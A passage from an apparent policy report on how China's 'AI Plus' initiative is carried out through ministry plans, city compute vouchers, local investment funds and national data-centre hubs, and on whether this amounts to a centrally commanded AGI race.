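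### From the State Council to a steel furnace

Sheehan describes such policies as "call-and-response". The leadership announces that a technology matters, and officials, companies and investors look for ways to respond, since responding helps an official's career. After the national AI plan of 2017, for example, a district police bureau in Beijing bought software for tracking people on camera, and an engineering university in Shandong opened a centre for medical and marine AI. Much of this activity is wasteful, but Sheehan believes the campaigns of 2015 and 2017 sped up the industries they targeted.

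This time the response began with sector plans. Within weeks, the National Development and Reform Commission and the National Energy Administration issued *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025). An *"AI + Education" Action Plan* followed. In January 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) set out to upgrade industrial networks at at least 50,000 companies by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China unveils plan to deepen integration of industrial internet, AI* (2026).

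Manufacturing shows the whole chain. Eight central bodies, led by the industry ministry, issued MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) in order to carry out the State Council's text. Here the targets become things that an official can count. By 2027, the ministries want:

- three to five general-purpose large models in deep use in manufacturing
- 1,000 high-level industrial agents
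- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
- 500 typical uses of AI to spread among factories
- 1,000 benchmark companies for others to copy

An appendix covers the industries one at a time. Steelmakers should use AI to monitor equipment, adjust production as it runs and trace defects, while clothing firms should use it to spot trends and repair blemishes in cloth. The ministries also mention high-end training chips and laboratories for brain-inspired AI, but most of the text is about machine tools, ships, medicines and furniture. They point to existing funding channels and a national investment fund for money, and encourage local governments to offer vouchers for computing power. They also warn companies against "rat race" competition (内卷), in which too many firms crowd into the same business.

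Shanghai's economic commission followed in July 2026 with its own measures, which open by citing the ministries' document (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2026), in *上海市进一步推动“AI+制造”发展的若干措施*). The measures also take up the ministries' "Model-Data Resonance" (模数共振) campaign, which is meant to get factories to turn their records into training data. The city offers up to 20 million yuan, about $3 million, for work on industrial models, coding models, agents and related technology, and the same maximum for platforms that organise factory data, including the know-how of veteran workers (老师傅). These sums could help a firm adapt AI to a production line, but they would cover little of the cost of a frontier model.

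Chongqing, a huge industrial city in the southwest, shows how a local government can promise to meet the headline target early without publishing a starting point. In December 2025 its government promised to raise the adoption rate above 70 per cent in 2026, a year before the national deadline, and to 80 per cent in 2027 (Chongqing's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025)). In July 2026 it adopted the national target of 90 per cent for 2030 in its five-year AI plan, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026). A table in that plan has a column for the situation in 2025, but the entry for the adoption rate is a dash.

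Eleven of the 13 indicators in the same table are only "expected". The two binding ones limit illegal information in training data to 5 per cent and require at least 90 per cent of what models generate to pass inspection. Officials in Chongqing may therefore face less trouble for missing their targets for computing power and adoption than for missing those for content. The plan does support a local institute for general AI, but the aim is to apply the institute's work in emergency services, hospitals, schools, transport and industry.

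State-owned enterprises have a separate chain of command. SASAC, the agency that supervises the centrally owned ones, co-signed the manufacturing opinions, which call for these companies to go first and to open their operations to large-scale AI trials. By November 2026, the agency had published about 100 model uses across 20 sectors, according to Science and Technology Daily's *'AI+' Initiative Powers Intelligent Transformation*. State firms had also assembled more than 1,000 datasets and built over 100 models for particular industries. The steelmaker China Baowu uses an AI controller for its furnaces, from mixing the raw materials to removing the slag. SASAC puts the gain at tens of millions of yuan a year, a small sum for a company of Baowu's size. Beyond applications, SASAC also guides state telecom operators in building computing clusters.

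The industry ministry's September 2026 plan for software follows the same pattern. Xinhua's *China looks to AI to sharpen software sector's competitive edge* (2026) reports that the ministry wants AI coding tools and platforms to reach more than 20,000 major software companies by 2028. It also wants 100 benchmark applications of agents and at least five high-quality open-source projects. By 2030, critical software systems should have had a full AI upgrade. The ministry measures success by how many companies use the coding tools. If it were following the dominance doctrine, which starts with AI taking over AI research, it might instead concentrate the best tools in a few leading laboratories, because that research consists largely of writing code.

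In late 2026 the Party's Central Committee, which ranks above the State Council, joined it in backing the policy. The two bodies issued opinions on "new quality productive forces", Xi's term for growth that comes from new technology, which call for AI Plus to be carried out in full. In the Economic Daily's *数智浪潮重塑千行百业* (2026), Zhu Keli, who runs a research institute on the new economy, contrasts China's approach with that of countries preoccupied with a race in foundation models, the large models on which developers build other products. He also says that China is working on chips, algorithms and basic theory, and that using models in factories and hospitals helps to improve them.

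### Why the leaders want it

China's population has fallen for four years in a row, and VandeHei notes that it has nearly as many people over 60 as the United States has people. With fewer workers for each pensioner, its economy can keep growing only if each worker produces more. Economists call the part of growth that does not come from adding labour or capital "total factor productivity", and Sheehan sees "new quality productive forces" as essentially a slogan for raising it.

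In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, Rebecca Arcesati of the German research institute MERICS argues that Xi wants new industries, home-made chips and an upgraded version of the factories China already has. She says he does not want to let ageing industries shrink and turn to services, as many rich countries do. Planners also see the factories as part of China's advantage, and the State Council's opinions list much the same strengths as the Five-Year Plan.

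The NDRC's choice of priorities fits these motives. In November 2026, NDRC official Wang Ruomeng said that AI projects would first address mining, work at height and disaster relief, according to the financial news outlet Yicai. These jobs are dangerous and hard to fill, so a robot that replaces a retiring miner eases a labour shortage. Automation elsewhere is riskier for the Party, because domestic demand is weak and youth unemployment is about 19 per cent, by VandeHei's figures. Replacing graduates with software would increase that unemployment.

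None of these motives depends on superintelligence. They explain AI Plus without a race, though a government with these problems could also hope that AGI would solve them.

### How much AI was in use by late 2026

Chinese officials publish widely differing figures for AI adoption. The industry ministry gave one in July, reported in Yicai's *工信部：上半年规模以上制造业企业AI技术应用普及率超过30%* (2026). *上半年制造业人工智能重点场景应用普及率超34%* (Ma and Wang, 2026) reports two more, which a research centre for industrial information security published in September. The highest figure comes from the NDRC and is reported in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026).

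| Measure | Figure | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Larger manufacturers that use AI technology, first half of 2026 | Over 30% | Yicai |
| Use of AI in "key scenarios" in manufacturing, first half of 2026 | 34.2%, up 5.5 points on the year before | Ma and Wang |
| Larger manufacturers that use large models to change how they do business | 10.6% | Ma and Wang |
| "Overall penetration rate" of AI in "key industries" | Over 80% | Xinhua |
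| Users of generative AI | Over 700 million people | Economic Daily |

None of these figures measures the rate for which the State Council set targets. The NDRC's 80 per cent is the least useful, because the report defines neither "key industries" nor "penetration". It might count any industry or company that uses AI at all. The manufacturing figures are more believable because they are lower and come with some description of what they cover. The 10.6 per cent is probably the best guide to how widely the newer technology is used, since "AI technology" can include the camera systems that factories used to check products years before ChatGPT. If use in key scenarios kept rising by 5.5 points a year, it would still be just under 60 per cent at the end of 2030.

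Adoption matters only if it changes results. Arcesati suggests that output per worker in each industry would be a better test than the number of robots. The Hefei branch of the national statistics bureau came a little closer to this when it surveyed 200 of the city's manufacturers and found that 44 per cent had lowered their costs with AI, by 7.1 per cent on average (Wei (2026), in *智赋制造 提质升级*). But Hefei is home to iFlytek, a leading AI company, and has subsidised the industry heavily, so the average Chinese city has probably done worse.

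China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026) reports that officials at the NDRC's November press conference counted more than 10,000 advanced smart factories. The article also quotes Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's think tank, who attributes the difficulty of adoption more to conditions in factories than to the models. Factories need very reliable systems and strict data, every production line is different, and AI projects cost a lot. If Yang is right, a somewhat better chatbot would do little for the typical factory, so planners have a practical reason to focus on datasets, standards and pilot projects. China now has more than 30 national pilot bases for this purpose, including one in Jinan for industrial software.

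### Can it succeed?

Sheehan sets out a case for AI Plus and a case against it, which begins with a shortage of money. Local governments have lost much of their income from land sales, so many cannot afford the response the leadership wants. Private investment in Chinese AI companies also fell, from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024 on the data he uses, while investment elsewhere soared. He thinks erratic policy between 2018 and 2023, including a crackdown on technology companies, taught investors not to rush into whatever the government recommends.

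He also objects that AI is harder to adopt than the technology behind Internet Plus. A restaurant could join a delivery app and take payments with little effort, but a company needs skilled staff or a specialised supplier to build a language model into its operations. State-owned enterprises are the easiest companies for the Party to mobilise, but they are not known for technical talent or speed.

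But the richest places, such as Beijing, Shanghai and Guangdong, still have money, and the useful experiments would happen there anyway. China also has more factories to experiment in than any other country, and they are close to the firms that make the hardware. The policy gives officials less reason to fear punishment if an AI experiment fails. The State Council's call for copyright rules that suit AI could encourage judges to let companies train on more material, which would cost the government almost nothing. The opinions also put science first among the six fields. Sheehan thinks the gains might be largest there, though he says he does not know what is holding that work back.

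Sheehan leans towards the view that the policy will do little to spread AI. He thinks China may well spread AI through its economy within five to ten years, perhaps faster than the United States, but mainly because of an economic recovery, technology that is cheaper and easier to use, and stubborn entrepreneurs. He expects documents like this to have most of their effect in the first two years, which in this case end in August 2027.

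Singer, his colleague at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, more bluntly predicts that the 90 per cent target will fail. In his account, during the internet boom of the 2010s Beijing signalled what it wanted, local governments and private investors supplied the money, and many projects failed while some succeeded. China's share of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups jumped from 11 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017. But in the year to early 2025, venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half. Singer adds that payment and delivery apps already worked when investors paid to spread them, whereas AI for a hospital needs months or years of development to fit the hospital's procedures and regulations. He expects most projects to stall without investors willing to wait that long.

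This argument is good for hospitals and factories but weaker as a prediction about the target, because an undefined rate that includes phones and other consumer devices could pass 90 per cent without any of that patient work. It also assumes that AI will stay as hard to install as it was in 2025, so Sheehan's caveat about easier technology applies here too. The manufacturing figures for 2026 show adoption growing at a moderate pace, which does not yet prove either of them wrong.

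## How do local governments pay for AI, and what do they get?

The State Council set targets for AI Plus but no budget, so provinces, cities and urban districts pay much of the cost. They have been spending on AI since 2017, which is long enough to see a pattern. Their programmes help show whether the central government commands AI development and what share of resources goes to frontier models, which are two of the signs of an all-in race.

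### Why cities compete

The Party appoints and promotes local leaders from above, using criteria it does not publish. MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018) explains that a technology endorsed by the State Council gives ambitious officials a new way to stand out. Officials also want investment. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) attributes the local rush into AI after DeepSeek's success partly to provincial leaders who hoped to attract companies and look competent.

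Anhui, an inland province west of Shanghai, promises official commendations for people and offices that do well under its three-year AI plan, *安徽省通用人工智能创新发展三年行动计划（2023—2025年）* (2023). A provincial leader heads a task force with seven working groups, which report every month.

It helps a local government to rank first in some area of AI. Early in 2026, Beijing reported the most registered large models in China, and Guangdong reported the most AI companies with the "little giant" label for specialist firms, according to Huanqiu's *拼抢新赛道!2026年各地拓展“人工智能+”有何新动向?*. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, ranks first for "green computing".

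This competition began well before the American chip controls of October 2022. The State Council published its AI plan in July 2017. In English translation, the plan has 530 words on goals and 6,704 on tasks, which include smart fisheries, parcel sorting and brain-inspired chips. MacroPolo, an American think tank, called the plan a "wish list" and contrasted it with China's high-speed railways, which central officials designed and state companies built at a cost of about $360 billion in ten years. For AI, the central government listed hundreds of things it wanted and left local officials to supply some of them.

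Local governments responded quickly. By February 2018, a development zone in Nanjing had put 8 billion yuan (then $1.3 billion) into a venture capital fund for AI and was offering 5 million yuan in research subsidies to each firm that moved in. The Beijing police bureau that bought tracking software paid 2.75 million yuan for it. The plan also called for basic research, but MacroPolo's *The Plan* mapped local projects and found that they concentrated heavily on particular applications.

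A shortage of chips cannot explain that choice, because Chinese firms could still buy the best American ones. But nobody was selling large language models in 2018, so local officials were not turning down a chance to build AGI. The episode mainly shows that when Beijing sets a broad national goal, local governments pay for things they can finish and show to visiting superiors. MacroPolo noted that Beijing took a more top-down approach to home-grown AI chips and military projects.

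### What a city can offer

The best-known subsidy is now the compute voucher, which pays part of a firm's bill for renting AI chips. National planners encouraged vouchers after a meeting in December 2023, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *From Vouchers to Visas*, but cities issue them and set the terms. In Shenzhen, a company gives its voucher to the data-centre operator as part payment, and the operator redeems it with the city after delivering the service (Shenzhen Science, Technology and Innovation Bureau, *深圳市科技创新局2026年度第一批深圳市训力券兑现项目申请指南*, 2026). Beijing refunds part of the bill afterwards (*算力券政策申报说明*, 2026).

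| City and type of applicant, 2026 | Maximum subsidy | Maximum share of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing: research institutes working on world models, robots, AI for science or agents | 30 million yuan | 50% |
| Beijing: industrial AI and software projects | 5 million yuan | 20% |
| Beijing: open-source projects | 1 million yuan | 20% |
| Beijing: newly registered models and agents | 300,000 yuan | 10% |
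| Shenzhen: organisations training large models | 10 million yuan | 50%, or 60% for start-ups |

Beijing gives its best terms to research. World models, which predict how an environment will change, are one proposed route to AGI, and the city's intended applicants include institutes like the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. This is some evidence of ambition beyond factory software. But Beijing also pays for open-source projects, which is hard to reconcile with a secret race. It also refuses to subsidise hardware that national authorities consider unsafe or advise against using, even if that slows an applicant down.

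Shanghai offers the largest package of vouchers. *上海市进一步扩大人工智能应用的若干措施* (2025), announced by the city's economic commission in July 2025, provides 600 million yuan of compute vouchers, 300 million yuan of model vouchers, which help firms pay to use someone else's model, and 100 million yuan of data vouchers. The total of 1 billion yuan, or about $150 million, is less than a five-hundredth of the 540 billion yuan China would have to spend to match the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP. If fifty cities each offered as much as Shanghai, the total would still be less than a tenth of that amount, and few cities are as rich.

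Investment funds involve larger sums. A city puts public money into a fund, which buys shares in companies and tries to attract other investors. Such funds predate the AI boom. Singer and Sheehan report that Chinese governments created an average of 238 venture funds a year between 2013 and 2018, many of them in inland areas that private investors avoided. The 2017 plan directed this existing system of funds toward AI.

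In April 2025 Hangzhou, the home of Alibaba and DeepSeek, published a draft plan for AI funds worth more than 100 billion yuan by the end of the year (Hangzhou Municipal Government's *杭州市建设人工智能产业发展高地实施方案（2025年版）* (2025)). The city wanted two world-class base models and at least 25 influential models for particular industries. The 100 billion yuan is almost a fifth of the Manhattan-scale benchmark, but it is the planned size of funds for a whole industry, and funds normally take years to invest their money. Jiujiang, a river port in Jiangxi province, is a better guide to actual spending. By June 2026 it had placed 1.085 billion yuan of a 2 billion yuan fund, mainly for power and computing infrastructure, according to Zhang and Xu (2026).

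Local governments can also act as customers. In August 2025 Anhui told officials to use "first purchase" and advance orders to give new AI products a market (Anhui Provincial People's Government, *Anhui Province issues Several Policies for Building a High Ground for Innovation*, 2025). When someone puts the first version of a new AI program to use, Shanghai covers up to 30 per cent of the contract, up to a maximum of 20 million yuan. Quanzhou, a manufacturing city on the southeast coast, offers smaller sums. It gives 50,000 yuan, about $7,400, for each outstanding AI consumer product, such as smart sports equipment, and up to 2 million yuan for a winning research project on "bottleneck" technologies, among them general-purpose large models and AI chips.

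Pilot zones combine several subsidies in one place. Recent packages target "one-person companies", in which a founder works with a team of AI agents. In July 2026 Shanghai's Yangpu district offered such founders a year's free workspace and flats from 1,000 yuan a month, with up to 20 million yuan for the communities that house them (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Yangpu unveils 1-year support package for OPC startups*, 2026). Huanqiu reports that the high-tech zone in Hefei, Anhui's capital, had launched a similar scheme in March, with compute vouchers of up to 10 million yuan, data vouchers of up to 1 million, model vouchers of up to 2 million and a housing subsidy of 36,000 yuan a year.

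Local governments have long used rent subsidies to attract graduates, and now use them to support AI. Zhuhai, near Macau, gives recent graduates free housing in the first year, 70 per cent off the rent in the second and 50 per cent off in the third, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. The city plans to provide 36,000 homes this way.

### What ten million yuan buys

Vouchers could give a company that wanted to train a frontier model at most 10 million yuan a year, or about $1.5 million. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* puts the most that one organisation can receive at between 1 and 10 million yuan a year, depending on the place. The dollar figure uses the rate of about 6.8 yuan to the dollar implied by Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts support for AI in manufacturing* (2026), which converted 20 million yuan to $2.95 million in July 2026.

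DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that the final training run of its V3 model had cost $5.6 million. A 10 million yuan voucher would have covered roughly a quarter of that, and a 1 million yuan voucher less than 3 per cent.

However, V3 was unusually cheap to train. DeepSeek estimated the cost by multiplying about 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, and left out earlier research and trial runs. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. A voucher for 10 million yuan would cover less than 1.5 per cent of that. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI projected that the largest training runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027, in which case the same voucher would cover about 0.15 per cent of one.

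The company must also find the rest of the money itself. MERICS says vouchers cover 10 to 30 per cent of a purchase on average. Even in Shenzhen, where they ordinarily cover 50 per cent, a company must make 20 million yuan of purchases to get the full 10 million. The subsidy therefore makes an existing plan cheaper but does little for a start-up without other funds. It also cannot make more chips available. When the first vouchers appeared, an analyst quoted in OODA Loop's *China offers AI computing vouchers to its underpowered start-ups* said they would help with cost but not with scarcity.

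The Foreign Policy Research Institute concludes that vouchers are suited to small, specialised models and to the cost of running existing ones. Shanghai's application documents also suggest this. Applicants have to submit logs of their chip use, and the sample form in *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026) shows a hypothetical firm renting 128 Nvidia A800 chips for 90 days. This is about a tenth of V3's chip-hours, on an older type of chip. Officials presumably chose an example they thought was typical.

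Some local grants are big enough to matter for research on general AI. Beijing offers a research institute up to 30 million yuan, about $4.4 million, which is nearly four-fifths of the cost of V3's final training run. Shanghai will give a new institute under a leading scientist up to 500 million yuan, about $74 million, over three to five years. That would support serious work on new methods, though one large frontier training run could use it all.

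### Three places, three specialisms

Beijing has universities, research institutes and many of the leading model companies, and it promotes itself as a centre of research. It added 38,000 petaflops of AI computing power in 2025, bringing its total to 60,000 (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second). But its plans for 2026 also include a national pilot base for AI applications and wider use of AI in hospitals, schools, finance and tourism. Its main target is an AI industry worth more than 550 billion yuan (Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026)). Shanghai announced in January that its own AI industry had passed that figure in 2025 (Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026)).

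Shenzhen makes electronics, and its plan for 2025 and 2026, reproduced by the technology news site Laoyaoba, is largely about machines. The city wanted more than 3,000 AI companies by 2026, at least ten of them valued at over $1 billion. Its research priorities included dexterous robot hands, high-powered joints, lighter skeletons and a "cerebellum" to control a robot's movements. It also listed very large models, alongside small ones that run on a device and efficient ones for answering users.

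Hohhot has cheap electricity and plenty of land, and its main AI business is housing computers. Lian (2026) puts its capacity at 125,000 petaflops, about twice Beijing's, although cities may count capacity differently. The city has set aside 128 million yuan a year for AI and green computing, including 50 million for compute vouchers, 25 million for data and 20 million for model vouchers. It also has a 3 billion yuan industry fund. Hohhot's slogan used to be "China's cloud valley", but the city now aims to be the "world's computing valley".

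This division of labour makes economic sense, and parts of it, such as putting data centres where electricity is cheap, might also suit a planner trying to build superintelligence quickly. But each city also runs its own funds, vouchers and applications programme, so money and chips stay in the place that raised or attracted them.

### Programmes with "general AI" in the title

Several local governments put 通用人工智能 in the names of their programmes. The contents show which sense of the term they had in mind.

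Beijing's measures of May 2023 are the best-known case. The official English version from Beijing Municipal Government (2023) translates the term as AGI. The research centre CSET translates it as "General Purpose Artificial Intelligence" in its version of a later city plan, Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote “AI+” (2024-2025)* (2024). CSET's translation fits the 2023 measures better. Six of the 21 measures concern applications in government services, healthcare, science, finance, self-driving cars and city management, and a promise to help residents with paperwork using "AGI technologies" makes sense only if these are chatbots.

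Three of the other measures deal with computing power, three with data, five with models and four with supervision. Only one, the promise to explore new paths, clearly concerns AGI in the strong sense. At the same time, the city launched an "AGI" partnership with Alibaba, Baidu and others that aimed for more than ten commercial applications a year (w.media's *Beijing Collaborates with Major Tech Firms to Boost AI Technology* (2023)). Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* took the city's documents as a sign of new official interest in general systems and noted that policymakers already saw computing power as a major obstacle.

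In a plan of October 2023, Anhui promised to be among the first to "enter the era of general AI" by 2025. It would do this through a scheme called "1+N+X", meaning one general model, a number of industry models built on it, and many applications. The industry models were for electric cars, marketing, offices, schools, hospitals and courts, among others. The province also wanted its general model to lead the country, and the plan separately backed brain-inspired AI and other routes to general AI. In August 2025 Anhui replaced its funding policy with a "Version 2.0", in which it again promised to help the province enter the era of general AI.

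The new version starts with applications. Anhui pays up to 20 per cent of the cost of selected projects, to a maximum of 10 million yuan. The projects for that year are in *2025年度安徽省人工智能场景创新项目榜单*, a list of what local organisations wanted built and how much each project was worth:

- an upgrade for an open-pit mine in Ma'anshan, 57.4 million yuan
- 3D displays of historic sites in Anqing, 50 million yuan
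- a platform for the herbal medicine trade in Bozhou, 41 million yuan
- a system to help doctors in Fuyang treat stomach cancer, 5 million yuan

If the province applies its formula to these sums, the mine will get the maximum of 10 million yuan and the hospital will get 1 million. It would be a mistake to count these projects as AGI spending just because of the programme's title.

Guangdong also has a "general AI" policy. Guangzhou, the provincial capital, drew partly on it for a draft plan to develop ten AI industrial parks, 100 demonstrations and 1,000 key companies. The draft also proposed up to 10 million yuan for each large new computing centre (Guangzhou Science and Technology Bureau's *广州市促进人工智能产业链高质量发展行动方案（2024—2026年）*).

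### Duplication, idle chips and debt

In July 2025 Xi Jinping complained about the results of this competition. He said local officials always proposed new projects in the same few areas, namely AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke* (2025) quotes him asking, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" The *People's Daily* put the remarks on its front page on 17 July, 11 days before Shanghai issued its 1 billion yuan of vouchers.

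The question can support either view of China's aims, because a leader might object to scattered projects out of a desire for a single concentrated effort or just out of worry about waste and falling prices. But the remarks show that local governments were not following a central plan for who should build what.

The most detailed account of the waste comes from state media. Three reporters for *Outlook Weekly*, a magazine of the Xinhua news agency, visited cities around the Yangtze delta and published *警惕算力招商内卷* (2026) in May 2026. Local officials said they knew they should act within their means but feared being left behind by neighbouring cities. One manufacturing city with little need for computing power copied its neighbours' vouchers and could not find takers for some of them. Another place built a large computing centre, although local demand was less than a third of its capacity. The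 centre may be able to sell the rest elsewhere, so that capacity is not necessarily idle.

Dagong Credit, a Chinese rating agency, describes low utilisation as a long-standing problem, with temporary shortages alongside long-term idleness. Some customers want a large training cluster, while others need only a little computing at a time. Data centres are often in the wrong region, and different makes of chip are hard to manage together. So a company can be short of chips while a city has spare ones. Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told the *China Securities Journal* (2026) in June that his company had never had quite enough computing power. Tencent invested 79.2 billion yuan in 2025, less than it had planned, because it could not buy enough GPUs. This was still nearly eighty times the value of Shanghai's vouchers.

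Beijing has tried to restrain the building of data centres, but local governments have found ways around its rules. According to *Outlook Weekly*, some have private companies build the centres and help to recruit tenants. Elsewhere, a state-owned firm buys servers and rents them out without formally building a centre, which avoids the central government's informal guidance. This counts against the idea of a centrally commanded race, because the central government struggles to stop even projects it considers wasteful, although it has begun trying to pool spare capacity.

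State-owned firms carry much of the cost. The head of one told *Outlook Weekly* that the city wanted cheap computing power to attract companies, and that private operators had refused to supply it. The subsidies go to the users, so his firm earns enough to cover its running costs but not the falling value of its equipment. AI chips age quickly, so this is a real loss even if it never appears in the city's budget. Some companies open a branch only to collect a subsidy. If they fail, they leave few assets for the city to sell.

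Many cities were already short of money. Singer and Sheehan describe local debt crises in 2022 and 2023 so severe that many governments could not pay salaries. The limits on vouchers show the gap between rich and poor places. *Outlook Weekly* reports that one southern city gives up to 10 million yuan a year, while a northeastern provincial capital has a limit of 1 million.

### The case for competition

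Local spending on AI can be wasteful and still be worthwhile, because a government that does not know which uses of AI will succeed may do well to let many cities try. MacroPolo expected the 2017 plan to lead to tens of billions of dollars of waste and corruption, but thought China's leaders expected this too and were betting on larger gains. The Foreign Policy Research Institute points out that China used the same method for steel, solar panels, batteries and electric cars. Some of those industries now have too many factories but also lead the world.

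Demand for AI is growing fast enough to make some of the early construction worthwhile. Chinese models processed about 100 billion tokens (word fragments) a day at the start of 2024 and over 140 trillion a day in March 2026, according to *Outlook Weekly*. A centre that was two-thirds unused in 2025 could find customers by 2027 if its chips are still worth using.

Open-weight models also help. Singer and Sheehan argue that it would make no economic sense for every province to train its own frontier model, but a province can adapt a free one from DeepSeek or Alibaba for its hospitals or mines at a fraction of the price. Duplicating that adaptation costs less than duplicating the training, and different places may learn different things from it.

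*China's Approach to AI* (Haiqing Yu, 2026) quotes an official slogan for the arrangement: "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." Companies seem to care more about what a location offers than about the vouchers. Infinigence AI grew from seven employees to more than 200 in two years at a government-backed centre in Shanghai. *How Shanghai is pairing policy and clustering to scale artificial intelligence* (Fan) reports that the company's chief executive, Xia Lixue, gives more credit to nearby computing power, suppliers and engineers than to any subsidy. A chip-design software firm that moved from Suzhou to Shanghai in early 2026 told *Outlook Weekly* much the same, and also mentioned the chance to try out its products.

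Successful firms have a reason to play down their subsidies. But many of the managers and officials the magazine interviewed wanted cities to spend less on computing power and do more to open factories and public services to AI trials. If local governments take that advice, even less of their money will go towards training models.

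## Is Beijing concentrating computing power?

Even if cities spread their money thinly, the central government could gather the country's best chips in a few places and reserve them for one project. Whether it is doing so is probably the strongest test of the Manhattan Project model.

Beijing clearly wants more say over where data centres go and how busy they are, but it is less clear whether Beijing also decides who gets to use them.

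### East Data, West Compute

Most of China's people and companies are in the east, where land and electricity are expensive. The west has fewer customers but plenty of land, wind and sunshine. In 2022 the government launched a programme called East Data, West Compute (东数西算) to move computing work west. It has eight national hubs. Four serve large markets: the region around Beijing, the Yangtze delta, the Greater Bay Area around Guangzhou and Shenzhen, and Chengdu-Chongqing. The other four are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou. The hubs contain ten planned clusters of data centres. BTW Media, a trade publication, put the expected investment at about 400 billion yuan a year.

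Qingyang, a city in Gansu, had no large server halls when planners approved it as a hub in 2021. By the end of 2025 it had more than 110,000 petaflops of computing power, and it expects to pass 200,000 by the end of 2026, according to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026). By March 2026 China's eight hubs together held over 80 per cent of the country's AI computing capacity.

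The hubs include the regions around Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Chongqing, where much of the economy is anyway, so the share held by any one city is a better measure of concentration. The industry ministry counted 2,185 exaflops nationwide in June 2026 (an exaflop is 1,000 petaflops), according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году* (2026). Hohhot's 125,000 petaflops, the figure given by Lian, would be about 6 per cent of that. The city of Beijing had 82,000 petaflops in mid-2026, or less than 4 per cent (Deng (2026), in *China, long seen as the world's factory*). Even if Qingyang meets its goal, it will have less than a tenth of the national total.

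The central government has recently tightened its rules on building data centres. Three central bodies have reportedly barred local governments and state-owned enterprises from building small ones, defined as those below 300 million yuan, 1,000 server racks and 2,500 kilowatts. Medium-sized projects need approval in advance, and large ones must be built in the national hubs. Projects outside the hubs lose subsidies and access to the grid, and developers who misreport a project's size cannot file a new one for three years. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) describes this as a move to "centrally rationing" construction and takes it as a sign of how important AI is to China's leaders.

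If the reports are accurate, this is better evidence of central command than anything in the local programmes. But the rules control where a data centre can be built, not who uses its chips. A government would want rules like these whether it was preparing a gigantic training cluster or trying to stop local data centres from standing idle.

### Computing power as a public utility

Chapter 12 of the 15th Five-Year Plan covers computing. Its title means roughly "strengthen the efficient supply of computing power, algorithms and data" (强化算力算法数据高效供给), and "efficient" seems to be the important word. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments on the plan, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues that export controls have pushed Beijing to get more out of the hardware it has. Under the plan, she says, a national network would send work to underused data centres,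 central planners would stop ill-considered local projects, and organisations would move from their own servers to public clouds.

The move to public clouds could help frontier developers more than the plan suggests. Schaefer names Alibaba and Huawei as examples of cloud companies that would benefit, and both also develop AI models. If thousands of offices gave up their own servers, more of China's scarce chips would end up with companies that know how to train a large model. But the computing power would be split among several rival companies, and the offices would still be using part of it.

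Paul Triolo of the Asia Society notes in the same collection that the government also wants to explore "ultra-large" clusters for AI. Of the plan's passages on computing, this one best fits the idea of a race. He lists it alongside state support for renting computing power, lower costs for small firms, and data centres near sources of green electricity. An all-in race would probably leave small firms with less computing power, at least at first.

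On 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, officials and engineers presented the national network as a future public utility. China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026) reports that Gao Wen, the laboratory director who had written about "strong AI" in the *People's Daily*, described three stages. The first is a real-time database of the country's computing resources, which already covered about 70 per cent of them. In the second, over the next five years, the network should begin to coordinate tasks for selected participants, at first within companies or between cooperating firms. In the last, tasks would move between providers without users knowing where the work is done. Gao thought this could take "one or two decades".

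Unlike a power grid, which delivers electricity to users, the network sends users' data and tasks to places with spare chips, as *People's Daily* explains. A hospital in Hubei can send a scan to an AI system and get a preliminary assessment in under ten seconds. Urgent jobs like this go somewhere close, while jobs such as film rendering can wait for cheaper capacity further away. In an official design for the network's nodes, the main functions are registering computing resources, trading them and scheduling tasks. A manager at the server maker Sugon told the *Guiyang Daily* that scheduling had raised use of the resources connected to a centre in Zhengzhou from less than 50 per cent to full load.

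Beijing has not given anyone the power to command all this capacity. The official action plan for linking computing power calls for a system that is "market-led" and "government-promoted" (市场主导、政府推动), with standard connections between public computing resources largely complete by 2028. Zhang Huawei, who manages China Mobile's scheduling platform, told the *People's Daily* that it was still an open question whether the network needs a unified scheduling authority. He also wanted to use market prices to match supply with demand.

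### Why a network is not a training cluster

Distant data centres can easily share the work of answering users' questions, because each answer is a separate job and a user in Shanghai will barely notice if chips in Gansu produce it. Training a large model is much harder to divide. Usually, each group of chips processes its own share of the training data and calculates how to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine what the model does. The groups then combine their adjustments and update the model. A training run repeats this cycle many thousands of times, and the chips do no useful work while they wait for data.

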